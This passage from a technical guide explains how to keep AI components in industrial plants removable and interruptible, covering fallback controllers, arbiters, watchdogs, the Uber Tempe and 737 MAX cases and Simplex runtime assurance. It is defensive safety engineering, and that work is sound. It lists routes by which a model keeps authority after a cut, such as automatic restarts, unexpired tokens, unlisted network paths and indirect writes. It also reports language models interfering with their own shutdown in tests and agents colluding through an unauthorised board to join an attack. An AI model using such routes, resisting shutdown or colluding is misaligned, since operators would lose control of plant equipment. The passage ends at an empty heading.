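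Some functions need only tolerate the loss of the model, which means they keep working acceptably after it stops, even if they share resources with it while both are running. For example, a historian that records a model's suggestions has less to store when they end. Tolerance does not protect a function from a model that is still running and misbehaving.

### What a shared cause costs

Engineers can put numbers on the difference that independence makes. Suppose an overheating trip has two channels, each with its own sensor, logic and relay, and either channel can trip the plant alone. A channel can fail without anyone noticing, for example if its sensor sticks at a normal reading, and the fault stays hidden until the next test. The probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the chance that the trip does not act when the plant needs it. For two channels, a simplified formula gives

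$$\text{PFD} = \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda T\big)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which one channel fails dangerously without anyone noticing, $T$ is the time between tests, and $\beta$ is the fraction of those failures that disable both channels at once. The formula assumes that $\lambda$ is constant, that $\lambda T$ is small, that every test finds every fault, and that repairs take no time.

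At time $t$ after a test, the chance that a channel has failed is about $\lambda t$. Its average over the interval $T$ between tests is $\lambda T/2$, the PFD of a single channel. If two channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed is about $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages to $(\lambda T)^2/3$. A common-cause failure disables both channels at once, so it contributes as much to the PFD as a single channel with failure rate $\beta\lambda$.

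With $\lambda$ = 0.02 per year and a test every year, $\lambda T$ is 0.02:

| Design | β | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | 1 in 100 |
| Two channels | 0 | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| Two channels | 0.1 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| Three channels | 0.1 | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| Two channels | 1 | 1 in 100 |

A fully independent second channel makes the trip 75 times more reliable. If one failure in ten is shared, the improvement is only about ninefold, and a third channel adds almost nothing. The shared failures move the trip from the range for safety integrity level (SIL) 3 to the range for SIL 2. Removing the shared cause would be a better use of money than adding another channel.

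For sensors and actuators, a checklist in the standard IEC 61508 gives a $\beta$ of about 1 to 10 percent. No comparable checklist exists for two trained models, and the formula describes random failures, whereas a model errs in particular conditions. Two copies of the same model make the same error when given the same input, so for that error $\beta$ is 1 and the second copy gives no protection. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, a company paper about its own control product, cite nuclear operating experience, where the main common-cause concern is a fault present in every identical copy of a program. They also argue that a model's confidence in its own output has the same blind spots as the output. Two different models trained on the same historian data fall somewhere between independent channels and identical copies. An owner who has no evidence for a smaller $\beta$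 should count them as one channel.

### The functions one by one

Almost every other function uses raw sensor readings, so a controller should get them from the instruments without going through the model. The model can receive a copy, but even that can delay the controller on an older serial line, where instruments answer one request at a time. If the model polls 50 values every second, the controller's requests have to queue. The controller's reading path must therefore be fully independent of the model. One solution is a gateway that reads each instrument once and gives the model the stored value. The model and the fallback controller can share a thermometer, as long as the safety trip has its own.

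Safety trips need full independence, including their own sensor, logic and actuator. The trip's threshold can also be a shared resource, which is easy to overlook. If it is stored in a database that the model can write to, a faulty model could raise it from 90 to 190 °C. The model may read the status of a trip. It may also request one, because a false request interrupts production but does not remove protection. It must not be able to block, delay or reset a trip.

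Actuator limits include the maximum opening of a valve and the fastest allowed change in a motor's speed. If only the model's own software applies them, a fault in that software can remove the limits and produce a dangerous command at the same time. The limits must be fully independent of that software, so they usually belong in the motor drive or the PLC, where the model has no write access. Google's data-centre system had two sets of limits, but only the set in the local control system would have kept working after a fault in the AI system.

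The arbiter, which decides which controller's commands reach the actuators, also needs to be fully independent of the model. If it runs on the model's computer and that computer freezes, nothing switches control to the fallback, and the model's last command stays in effect.

The fallback controller needs its own processor, program and setpoints. Its tuning can also depend on the model, which is easier to miss. If the model adjusts the fallback's gains as conditions change, a faulty model may leave bad values behind, so the fallback should load engineer-approved gains when it takes over. The fallback can share a valve with the model, because losing the model does not affect the valve, and a stuck valve would stop any controller from working.

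Alarms for temperature, pressure and loss of flow need to be fully independent of the model, because operators rely on them more once it is off. An extra alarm, such as a prediction that a filter will clog next week, can depend on the model if the screen shows when the prediction has stopped. The operator display also needs to be fully independent. If the model's server generates the screens, shutting it down takes away the operators' view of the plant just as they have to take over. Pages that show only the model's advice can go offline with the model.

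Most controllers time their loops with an internal counter, so they keep working if they lose the clock signal from the model's server. Their clocks then drift apart, typically by a second or two a day, which makes it harder to put records from different machines in order. The arbiter needs more protection, so it should measure the age of the model's last heartbeat with its own counter that only counts upwards. If it used the time of day, a correction that set the clock back by 60 seconds would make a stopped model appear to be running for an extra minute.

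The plant can tolerate a brief loss of logging, since no control loop needs the historian to calculate its next command. Anyone investigating the shutdown will still need the records, so the historian should have storage that the model cannot fill.

Control and safety equipment needs a power supply fully independent of the model's. A 100-watt-hour backup battery can run controllers that draw 200 watts for 30 minutes, but it lasts less than three minutes if someone also plugs in a 2,000-watt model server. The circuits should also let staff cut power to the model alone, unlike the cutout switches on the Boeing 737 MAX, which disabled the pilots' electric trim along with the automatic trim.

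A shared network can fail from overload as well as from a broken cable. In 2006, heavy traffic on the plant network at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama made the controllers of two recirculation pumps stop responding. The pumps stopped, and the operators shut down the reactor by hand. No AI was involved, but a model that downloads years of sensor data could overload a network similarly. In a fictional planning example, CISA limits such data collection to 80 percent of the network's bandwidth. Links that carry setpoints and reports can stay on the shared network if the control loops can run without them, but trips and their sensors need separate wiring. CISA also recommends that the plant push data out to the model, so that the model has no permanent connection into the control network.

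If the model shares an account with the operators or the historian, revoking that account to stop the model locks them out too. The model therefore needs its own account, and CISA also advises owners to give the AI a distinct identity in the logs. Operators need a local login that works when the central login server is down. Full independence from the model matters most for the credentials that authorise someone to switch it off.

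### What the safety standards require

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, distinguishes a plant's ordinary control system from the systems that perform its safety functions. Its 2010 edition lets an owner leave the control system outside the safety rules only if it is independent of the safety functions and the owner has considered every reasonably foreseeable way it could fail dangerously. The owner also may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If any of these conditions is not met, the control system counts as safety-related and has to satisfy the standard.

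An AI component that sets or performs control is part of the control system, so the same conditions apply to it. Its failure rate matters even if the trip is fully independent. Suppose the plant needs the two-channel trip from the table, with $\beta$ = 0.1, once every ten years. The trip then fails when needed about once in 9,000 years. If a new model makes the plant reach its limit once a year, the same trip fails when needed about once in 900 years.

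IEC 61511 applies the same principles to chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. The ordinary control system must be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system, unless the owner builds it to the standard's own safety rules. The standard also restricts which devices the two systems can share. A fuel valve that sticks open can overheat a furnace and prevent the trip from shutting off the fuel, so the systems may share such a valve only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. A protective function inside the ordinary control system may be credited with reducing risk at most tenfold. A check on the model's commands that runs there is therefore worth having, but it cannot replace a trip that must reduce risk a hundredfold.

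IEC 61508 was not written for trained models, and it advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) states that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. Testing is part of the difficulty, because a model that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

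TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It also grades uses of AI by their effect on safety. At one level, the AI is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly, for example by making the plant need it more often. At the lowest level, segregation and limits on the AI's behaviour prevent indirect effects too. A model that somebody may need to switch off at any time should be at the lowest level.

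TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information rather than requirements. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is meant to add requirements. According to the German standards body DIN, Part 1 describes requirements for the same three uses, to apply alongside existing safety standards. Part 2 is proposed as guidance, and Part 3 contains examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and DIN still listed Part 1 as a project in May. In August, the British standards body BSI listed the 2024 edition of TR 5469 as current.

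An owner who wants to put a model inside a trip therefore has a technical report and unfinished drafts to work from, whereas established standards cover a conventional trip around a plant that a model controls. The answer is clearer for large language models, which CISA says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

### Hidden dependencies

Conventional functions often depend on a model because they use its outputs as data. LDRA, a maker of software testing tools, notes that few if any embedded systems consist entirely of machine learning, and that conventional programs more commonly use machine learning outputs. Such a program can pass every review of its own code and still fail when the model stops.

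A function can still depend on the model when their software is separated. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, lets a manufacturer split a system into items with different safety classes if the segregation prevents one item from harming another. A crash in a less critical item then leaves the critical one running. But the critical item can still act on a wrong or outdated value if it gets that value from the less critical one.

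A plant can come to depend on a learned soft sensor long after installing it. Suppose a refinery's laboratory measures the purity of a product twice a day, and a model estimates it every minute from temperatures, pressures and flows. At first, operators only watch the estimate. After some months, engineers connect it to a PID loop that adjusts the heating. Because the estimate agrees well with the laboratory's measurements, managers reduce sampling to once a week. If someone then switches the model off, the loop has no purity measurement, and the laboratory no longer has the staff to provide one. The plant could go back to controlling a temperature inside the column, but only if somebody has kept that loop tuned.

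A soft sensor also cannot serve as an independent check on the instruments it uses. If it estimates flow partly from a pressure reading and the pressure transmitter drifts, the estimate drifts too, so an engineer who checks the pressure reading against that estimate may miss the error.

When a model computes an alarm, operators can't tell from its silence whether the machine is healthy or the model is off. Suppose a pump bearing has a conventional alarm at 85 °C and a trip at 100 °C. Engineers add a model that detects bearing wear days in advance, come to see the conventional alarm as a nuisance, and raise its threshold to 95 °C. If a bearing then heats up by 1 °C a minute while the model is off, operators have 5 minutes between the alarm and the trip instead of 15. The threshold should stay at 85 °C, and the display should raise a separate alarm when the model's warnings become unavailable.

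Purchased equipment can add dependencies on AI. CISA says some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. It advises owners to have vendors disclose how their products use AI and where the models run, and to give the operator control over disabling AI features. Without that information, an owner may switch off the model they know about while another keeps running inside a purchased controller.

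### The removal test

The removal test is a way to find these links on paper. It needs a data-flow diagram with a box for each component and an arrow for everything one component supplies to another. Apart from measurements and commands, the arrows should include power, time signals, logins and software licences. The test then goes as follows:

1. Delete the model and every arrow that leaves it.
2. For each box that has lost an input, write down what it does without it. Accept a substitute only if it is already installed and works without the model.
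3. If a box can no longer do its job, delete it and the arrows that leave it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing more to delete.
5. Check that every function the plant needs is still on the diagram.

Suppose the model in a cooling plant supplies a corrected water temperature, a forecast of the afternoon's cooling load and a warning about clogged filters.

| Pass | Box that loses an input | What it does without the input | Result |
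|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chiller's PID loop | Has no other water temperature to use | Deleted |
| 1 | Sequence of Operations | Uses a fixed timetable instead of the forecast | Stays |
| 1 | Filter page on the display | Shows a conventional pressure alarm, which comes later | Stays |
| 2 | Pump sequence | Waits for a "running" signal from the chiller loop | Deleted |
| 2 | Historian | Still stores the raw readings | Stays |
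| 3 | Low-flow alarm | Stays silent unless the pump sequence reports that the pumps are on | Deleted |

The low-flow alarm has its own flow meter and takes no data from the model, yet removing the model disables it. The pumps could then stop without an alarm sounding. A spare thermometer giving raw readings on the chiller loop would keep the loop, the pump sequence and the alarm working without the model.

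The diagram shows only the known links. A live test, in which staff disconnect the model's computer and disable its accounts, can reveal the rest. CISA advises owners to test AI systems on separate infrastructure before moving them to production, and staff could try the removal there first. On the real plant, the test needs a fully staffed shift and has to last until conditions change, because a loop that only holds its last value can look healthy until then.

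### The Tempe crash

The removal test finds functions that stop when the model stops, but it misses functions that are turned off only while the model is running, as emergency braking was in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the car's data that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

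Uber's automated driving system identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit a pedestrian at 39 mph. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second pause at that point, during which the human operator was supposed to take over. After the pause, the system still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent the collision altogether.

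Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. It worked when a person was driving, but the installation switched it off whenever Uber's system drove. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons, both involving resources the two systems shared. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent braking commands.

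Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic, because Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the 43 mph limit of the pedestrian function. A closed-track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the general result. The standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

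Uber's own system did not adequately replace Volvo's automatic braking. It limited its braking to 0.71 g, while police found that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's braking without replacing its full capabilities removed a layer of safety redundancy and increased the risk. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. The missing braking was only part of the failure, because according to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

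When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies had agreed when each system's braking command takes priority. They could have made both changes before the crash.

Owners can look for similar conflicts by putting the model back on the data-flow diagram and marking every function that it or its installation disables, overrides or delays. Any ordinary control function that is marked has to resume automatically when the model loses authority, and no safety function should be marked.

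## Cutting the model's authority over the actuators

A fallback controller that is fully independent of the model can still lose control of the plant if the model keeps sending commands to the same valve. In the cooling plant, a command starts in the model's program, which logs in to the building management system (BMS). The command then crosses the plant network, passes the arbiter and reaches the valve. An owner can interrupt it at any of these points.

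### Five places to make the cut

The times below are rough, and they start when somebody or something triggers the cut.

| Cut | Time to take effect | What else it disables | What it leaves in force | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the model's process | About a second | Forecasts and soft sensors in the same program | Setpoints, controller settings, queued commands, scheduled tasks | Other software restarts the model |
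| Revoke its credentials | Seconds to hours | Everything else that uses the account | The same, plus sessions that are already open | The equipment never checks credentials |
| Close its network path | Seconds | Other traffic on the link | Setpoints, settings, and commands that have already crossed | The model has a second path |
| Block its commands at the arbiter | One control cycle, e.g. 0.1 s | Nothing | Changes the model made by another route | The arbiter has a fault |
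| Turn a hard-wired selector at the actuator | About 0.02 s | Software limits and remote control upstream of the switch | The valve's position and settings stored in its drive | A contact sticks |

Server software often restarts a program that stops unexpectedly, and a standby server may start a second copy within seconds. To switch the model off, the administrator has to disable both the automatic restart and the standby copy before ending the process.

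Revoking credentials can be slow because a login usually produces a token, a digital pass valid for a fixed time. Many systems check only whether the token has expired, so they keep accepting it after the administrator has closed the account. In the server room described earlier, detecting a crash by heartbeat and starting the standby cooling take four of the 12 minutes available, which leaves eight for the token to expire. A five-minute token would expire in time, but an hour-long one might not.

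Some equipment has no login. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many pumps and drives still use, lets any computer that can reach a device write to it. Revoking the model's login would then block its commands to the BMS, but the model could still write directly to any such pump it can reach.

A network cut can also take longer than expected. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the model's existing connection stays open until the administrator clears it. A more selective cut blocks only the model's writes. In Modbus, for example, function code 3 reads a register and function code 6 writes one. A gateway that passes only read requests removes the model's authority but still supplies it with telemetry, so staff can see what it would have done.

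A network cut is most likely to fail when the model has a connection that nobody has listed, such as a vendor's cellular modem. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software company's executive, describes a similar oversight at the AI developer Anthropic, where a configuration error left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet and a handful of models reached real systems. The executive concludes that owners need to know which credentials and network paths an agent can reach, and be able to revoke its access to one system without affecting the others.

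The arbiter is the best place to cut the model's authority first. It switches to the fallback controller's command in the next cycle, while the model, the network and the historian keep running. But it can block only the commands that pass through it.

A hard-wired selector works even if every computer has frozen. Many building pumps already have one, a switch marked hand, off and auto. In the "hand" position, the pump runs regardless of BMS commands and ignores any interlock in the BMS software, so hard-wired trips have to act downstream of the switch. If a relay does the switching, its unpowered position should select the fallback controller, so that a broken wire removes the model's authority. Relay contacts can weld together, so designers add a second pair that moves with the first and shows whether the relay has switched. A plant with forty valves would need forty selectors, so most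 owners will want them only on the few actuators that can do serious harm.

When there is time for all the cuts, the sensible order is roughly from the plant back to the model. The operator first blocks the model's commands at the arbiter, or turns the selector if the arbiter doesn't respond. The network engineer then closes the write path, and the administrator revokes the credentials and finally ends the model's process. Ending the process first would leave the model's last setpoint in force with nothing yet to replace it.

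### Commands and settings that outlast the cut

*AI’s kill switch*, a Gulf News opinion piece about business software, describes an AI agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, has completed or can still be stopped. The same applies to a plant, where the instruction may be to close a valve.

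Suppose the model sends 12 setpoints to a gateway, which forwards one every five seconds over a slow serial line. If an administrator ends the model's process just afterwards, the gateway keeps forwarding the queued commands for another minute. The administrator could empty the queue by hand but might easily forget, so it is safer to give every command an expiry time, as OpenAPS does with its temporary insulin rates, and have the receiving controller reject expired commands.

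Expiry does not stop a command that was issued before the cutoff and is still fresh when the model regains authority. To catch these commands, the arbiter can number each period of authority and discard any command that carries an earlier period's number. If the model loses authority in period 17 and regains it in period 18, the arbiter discards a delayed command numbered 17, even if it is only seconds old.

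Settings last longer than commands. A model that tunes controllers may have changed a gain, an alarm threshold or a pump's minimum speed, and each value stays until somebody changes it back. The owner needs an approved copy of every setting the model can change, stored where the model cannot write. After the cut, a conventional program compares the plant's current settings with that copy and lists the differences. An engineer should review the list before restoring anything, because the plant may now be in a state where restoring an old value would cause a jump.

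### Why silence should withdraw authority

Shutdown is safer if the model has authority over the actuators only while the arbiter keeps receiving a fresh heartbeat from it. A broken cable, a frozen computer or an empty battery then ends that authority automatically. If shutdown instead depends on a message telling the model to stop, a broken cable blocks the message and the model keeps its authority.

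The usual device for this is a watchdog timer, the same kind of timer that makes an industrial loop shed. Its main setting is how much silence to tolerate. At the server room's rate of one heartbeat every ten seconds, the model sends 8,640 a day. Suppose the network loses one in a thousand at random. With a loss probability of $p$ per heartbeat, the chance that $n$ in a row go missing is $p^n$, and the arbiter takes control from a healthy model about this often:

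| Missed heartbeats before handover | Time to notice a crash | Unnecessary handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | About 9 a day |
| 2 | 20 s | One in about 4 months |
| 3 | 30 s | One in about 300 years |

The last figure is far too optimistic for a real network, where a fault tends to lose many messages together. Engineers should record the gaps on the actual network for a few weeks before choosing the setting.

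The arbiter can also freeze, so it needs its own watchdog in a separate circuit. For example, the arbiter might reset the watchdog every 100 milliseconds. If 200 milliseconds pass without a reset, the watchdog cuts the current to the relay in the hard-wired selector, which switches control of the valve to the fallback controller. This works only if the fallback controller runs on different hardware from the arbiter. Some watchdogs also react to resets that come too early, because a program stuck in a short loop may reset the timer thousands of times a second without doing anything else.

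If a timer withdraws the model's authority when messages stop arriving, anyone who can jam the network, and any fault that blocks it, can force the plant onto its fallback. That is tolerable if the fallback can run the plant adequately for as long as the outage lasts. If the Chinese press account is right, the Wuhan robotaxis stopped in their lanes when they lost contact with the cloud. The timer should transfer authority from the model to another controller, and stop the plant only if no controller can run it.

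### Keeping the arbiter on time

An arbiter that shares a computer with the model can fail even if the arbiter itself has no faults. A model that uses all the processor time or memory may delay the arbiter by several seconds, just when the model's commands most need checking.

Partitioning prevents this by giving each program a fixed share of the computer. ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft computers, partitions both time and memory. In every 100 milliseconds, for example, the operating system might give the arbiter 10 milliseconds, the fallback controller 20 and the model 60, leaving 10 unused. If the model has not finished after its 60 milliseconds, the operating system pauses it and runs the arbiter on schedule. The hardware also blocks each program from writing to another's memory, so a crash in the model cannot corrupt the arbiter's data.

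Partitions on one chip still share some resources. Large models read a lot of data from memory, so a model on one processor core can slow memory access for a program on another. An arbiter that needs 6 milliseconds when it runs alone might then need 12 and overrun its 10-millisecond slot. Heat has a similar effect, because many chips slow every core when they get too hot. Engineers therefore have to measure the arbiter's slowest cycle while the model runs at full load.

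Separate hardware avoids most of this trouble. In a plant, the arbiter can often run on the PLC that already controls the equipment, while the model runs on a separate server. Cars and drones have less room and power for a second computer, so partitioning is more attractive there.

Even on separate hardware, the arbiter can stall if it requests a command from the model and waits for a reply. The model should leave its latest command in a mailbox that the arbiter reads once per cycle. If the mailbox holds no fresh command, the arbiter uses the fallback's command. The arbiter should also read at most one message per cycle and discard the rest, so that a faulty model cannot overload it by sending thousands of messages.

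### The no-bypass condition

None of these measures helps if the model can reach the valve by another route. The no-bypass condition has two parts:

1. Every command from the model passes through the cut.
2. The model cannot write to the arbiter, its configuration or the fallback controller.

Sending a command to the arbiter's mailbox does not count as writing to the arbiter, as long as the arbiter treats the command only as a request. The guarantee for automatic switching in the next section depends on the same condition.

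Owners can check the first part by drawing a diagram with an arrow from A to B wherever A can change something in B, then removing the arbiter and following the arrows from the model. Any remaining route to an actuator is a bypass, even if it is indirect. For example, if the model can edit a timetable in a database, and the BMS reads the timetable to start chillers, the model can start chillers without sending a command. A model that acts as a soft sensor also has a bypass, because a false temperature reading moves the valve just as a command would. Cutting off that model requires switching the PID loop to a real thermometer.

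Testers can check the second part by putting the arbiter back and looking for routes from the model to the arbiter's program, limits and watchdog settings, and to the accounts of the people who can change them. The search also has to cover the fallback controller.

Computer security has had a similar rule since James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. The study described a "reference monitor", a component that must check every access to data, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify completely. The last requirement is a good reason to use an arbiter of a few hundred lines of code rather than one that contains a trained model.

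In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia loaded their own code into Triconex safety controllers. Each controller has a physical key that blocks changes to its program when turned to the "run" position, but staff had left the key in the "program" position. No AI component was involved, but a model with access to the engineering workstation the intruders used would have been just as able to change the controllers' code.

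### A language-model agent with engineering credentials

Engineering credentials let their holder change a controller's program and settings, which a setpoint optimiser has no need to do. Suppose an owner gives them to a language-model agent, a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, and asks it to cut the cooling plant's energy use. After twenty minutes, an operator sees the water getting too warm and stops the agent. These changes remain:

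| What the agent did | State after the stop | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the chilled-water setpoint from 44 to 48 °F | In force | The arbiter uses the fallback's setpoint |
| Raised a loop's gain from 5 to 15 percent per K | In force | An engineer reloads the approved gain |
| Scheduled a chiller to stop at 18:00 | Pending | An operator deletes the task |
| Loaded a new program into the pump PLC | Running | An engineer reloads the approved program |
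| Created an account for a reporting script | Usable | An administrator deletes the account |

The arbiter handles only the setpoint. The other changes bypassed it, and if the arbiter runs on the pump PLC, the agent may have overwritten it. An agent with unrestricted engineering credentials therefore violates the no-bypass condition as soon as it logs in, even if it never makes a mistake.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice followed several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had sanctioned, and formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*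 that this may take more than stopping the agent's process. The controls should also quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. If staff cut the link between the model and the harness, the harness gets no new instructions, but a script it has already started can keep writing to the plant. Restricting the network stops the script. Neither step reverses the changes listed in the table.

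*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) also lists the NCSC's four levels of network access: unrestricted internet access, a list of approved destinations, access only to the model's own service, and no external access, with the model running inside the agent's sandbox (a closed environment that limits what it can reach). An agent without an internet connection can still reprogram every PLC on the local network, so even the most restrictive level does not necessarily remove its authority over the plant. That level also leaves staff no outside link to the model to cut, so they need a way to stop it on site.

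Some of the NCSC's advice on credentials applies well to plants. Each agent should have its own account and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. A proxy, a program between the agent and the equipment, can add the password to each request so that the agent never holds it. If the proxy is the only route to the equipment, blocking the agent there takes effect at the next request, without waiting for a token to expire.

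Withholding the engineering credentials from the agent is better still. The agent works on an offline copy of the PLC program and proposes a change. An engineer compares the new version with the old, tests it, turns the controller's key to "program", loads the change and turns the key back. Every change therefore takes an engineer's time, which removes part of the reason for having an agent. CISA recommends a similar check where AI updates control logic, with points at which a person can intervene, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. For repetitive tasks, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA and other agencies co-wrote, advises organisations to consider lower-risk options than an agent. A fixed script that adjusts one gain within approved limits would often be enough.

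Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so no cut should rely on the agent's cooperation. Owners can test the cut with what Homeland Security News Wire calls a stand-down drill, which checks that an agent can no longer reach any system after an order to stop. The drill has to include agents that work together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages through an unauthorised board, and some 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. In a plant, staff could stop every agent, try a harmless write to a spare register with each agent's account, and confirm that the equipment refuses it. They should then watch the equipment's settings until the longest scheduled task would have run.

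### The cutout switches on the Boeing 737

A cut can also remove too much. The horizontal tail of a Boeing 737, the stabiliser, tilts to keep the aircraft balanced, which pilots call trimming. An electric motor moves the stabiliser on command from the pilots' thumb switches or the automatic systems. Pilots can also move it by hand, using a wheel beside their seats.

The 737 NG, the generation before the MAX, had two cutout switches for this motor. One blocked the pilots' thumb switches and the other blocked only the automatic commands. On the MAX, Boeing changed the wiring so that either switch blocked both the thumb switches and the automatic commands. A crew that cut off the automation therefore also lost its own electric trim and had to turn the trim wheel by hand.

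The MAX also had a new automatic function, MCAS, which trimmed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly before two crashes, which killed 189 people in Indonesia in 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in 2019. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, the stabiliser was at 4.6 units before MCAS first acted on the second flight. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

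| Seconds after MCAS first acted | Event | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS trims nose down for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 12 | The pilots trim nose up electrically | 2.4 |
| 20 | MCAS trims nose down | 0.4 |
| 28 | The pilots trim nose up electrically | 2.3 |
| 35 | The first officer calls for the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 41 | MCAS commands nose down, but the stabiliser does not move | 2.3 |
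| 191 | Two brief electric inputs by the pilots | 2.3, from 2.1 |
| 200 | MCAS trims nose down | 1.0 |

The cut worked: at second 41, MCAS sent a command and the stabiliser did not move. But the stabiliser was left at about half its original setting, and the crew could not correct that by hand because the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads on the tail made the trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The electric inputs at second 191 moved the stabiliser, so the crew had evidently switched the motor back on. That also restored MCAS, which trimmed the nose down again nine seconds after those inputs, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

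The cutoff for an AI component should be on the model's own branch, before its commands join those of the operators and the fallback controller. A switch at the shared motor also prevents them from using the motor to correct what the automation has done. People will then be tempted to switch the automation back on to regain the motor, as this crew apparently was.

The older wiring might not have saved the Ethiopian flight. Boeing's checklist for a runaway stabiliser also told NG crews to use both switches, so a crew that followed it would have lost electric trim on either aircraft. The NTSB argued in its comments on the Ethiopian investigation that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. The engines had stayed near take-off thrust, which kept the speed high and made the manual trim wheel hard to turn. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same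 fault in the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand with the wheel.

A switch that cuts off all command sources can also be useful, because a selective switch helps only if the crew knows which source is at fault. The MAX's switches would stop unwanted trim caused by a jammed thumb switch as well as by MCAS. A plant can have both, with one control that removes only the model's authority and a separate, clearly different one that disconnects the actuator.

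MCAS was conventional automation with a few fixed rules, so the case is better evidence about where to put a switch than about how quickly people would recognise a faulty model. Before the MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration required software that compares two sensors, lets MCAS act only once per event, and limits its trim to what pilots can counter with the control column. An arbiter can limit an AI model in the same way, so that the fallback controller can recover the plant from any valve position the model sets.

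## Deciding automatically when to switch

An arbiter has to predict where each command would take the plant in order to keep the model from taking it into a state the fallback cannot recover from. A heartbeat timer cannot do this, because it reacts only when the model stops responding.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for such an arbiter is the Simplex architecture. Engineers presented it in the 1990s as a way to upgrade control software on a running system, and Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* set out the general idea. The architecture pairs an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe with a baseline controller that performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module passes on the advanced controller's commands as long as the baseline controller could still keep the plant safe. In a plant with AI, these three parts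 correspond to the model, the fallback controller and the arbiter.

Simplex is the classic form of runtime assurance, which keeps an unverified controller safe by monitoring it in operation and overriding it when needed. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the runtime layer for physical systems that contain large language models and similar general-purpose models.

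The arbiter has to check whether the plant is in the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback controller can still keep it safe. Checking whether the plant is safe now is not enough. A car travelling at 10 m/s, five metres from a wall, has not hit anything, but ordinary brakes can no longer stop it in time.

To define it exactly, let $s$ be the state of the plant, $f(s,a)$ the state one time step after command $a$, and $\beta(s)$ the command that the fallback controller would give. The recoverable set $R$ is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

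$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R$$

If the system starts inside the set $R$ under the fallback controller, it stays inside. The arbiter uses the fallback's command whenever the model's command $a$ would give $f(s,a) \notin R$.

If the plant starts in $R$, it never leaves. At each step, the arbiter either passes on a command that keeps the plant in $R$ or uses the fallback's command, which does so by definition. Since $R$ contains no unsafe state, the plant stays safe however the model chooses its commands.

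The same argument applies when a person orders the shutdown. Because the arbiter has kept the plant in the recoverable set, an operator can withdraw the model's authority at any moment without first checking whether it is safe to do so, and a crash of the model is equally harmless. However, the proof covers only the fallback controller as engineers analysed it. If that controller starts with a badly wrong integral term, it may fail from a state they counted as recoverable.

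### A braking example

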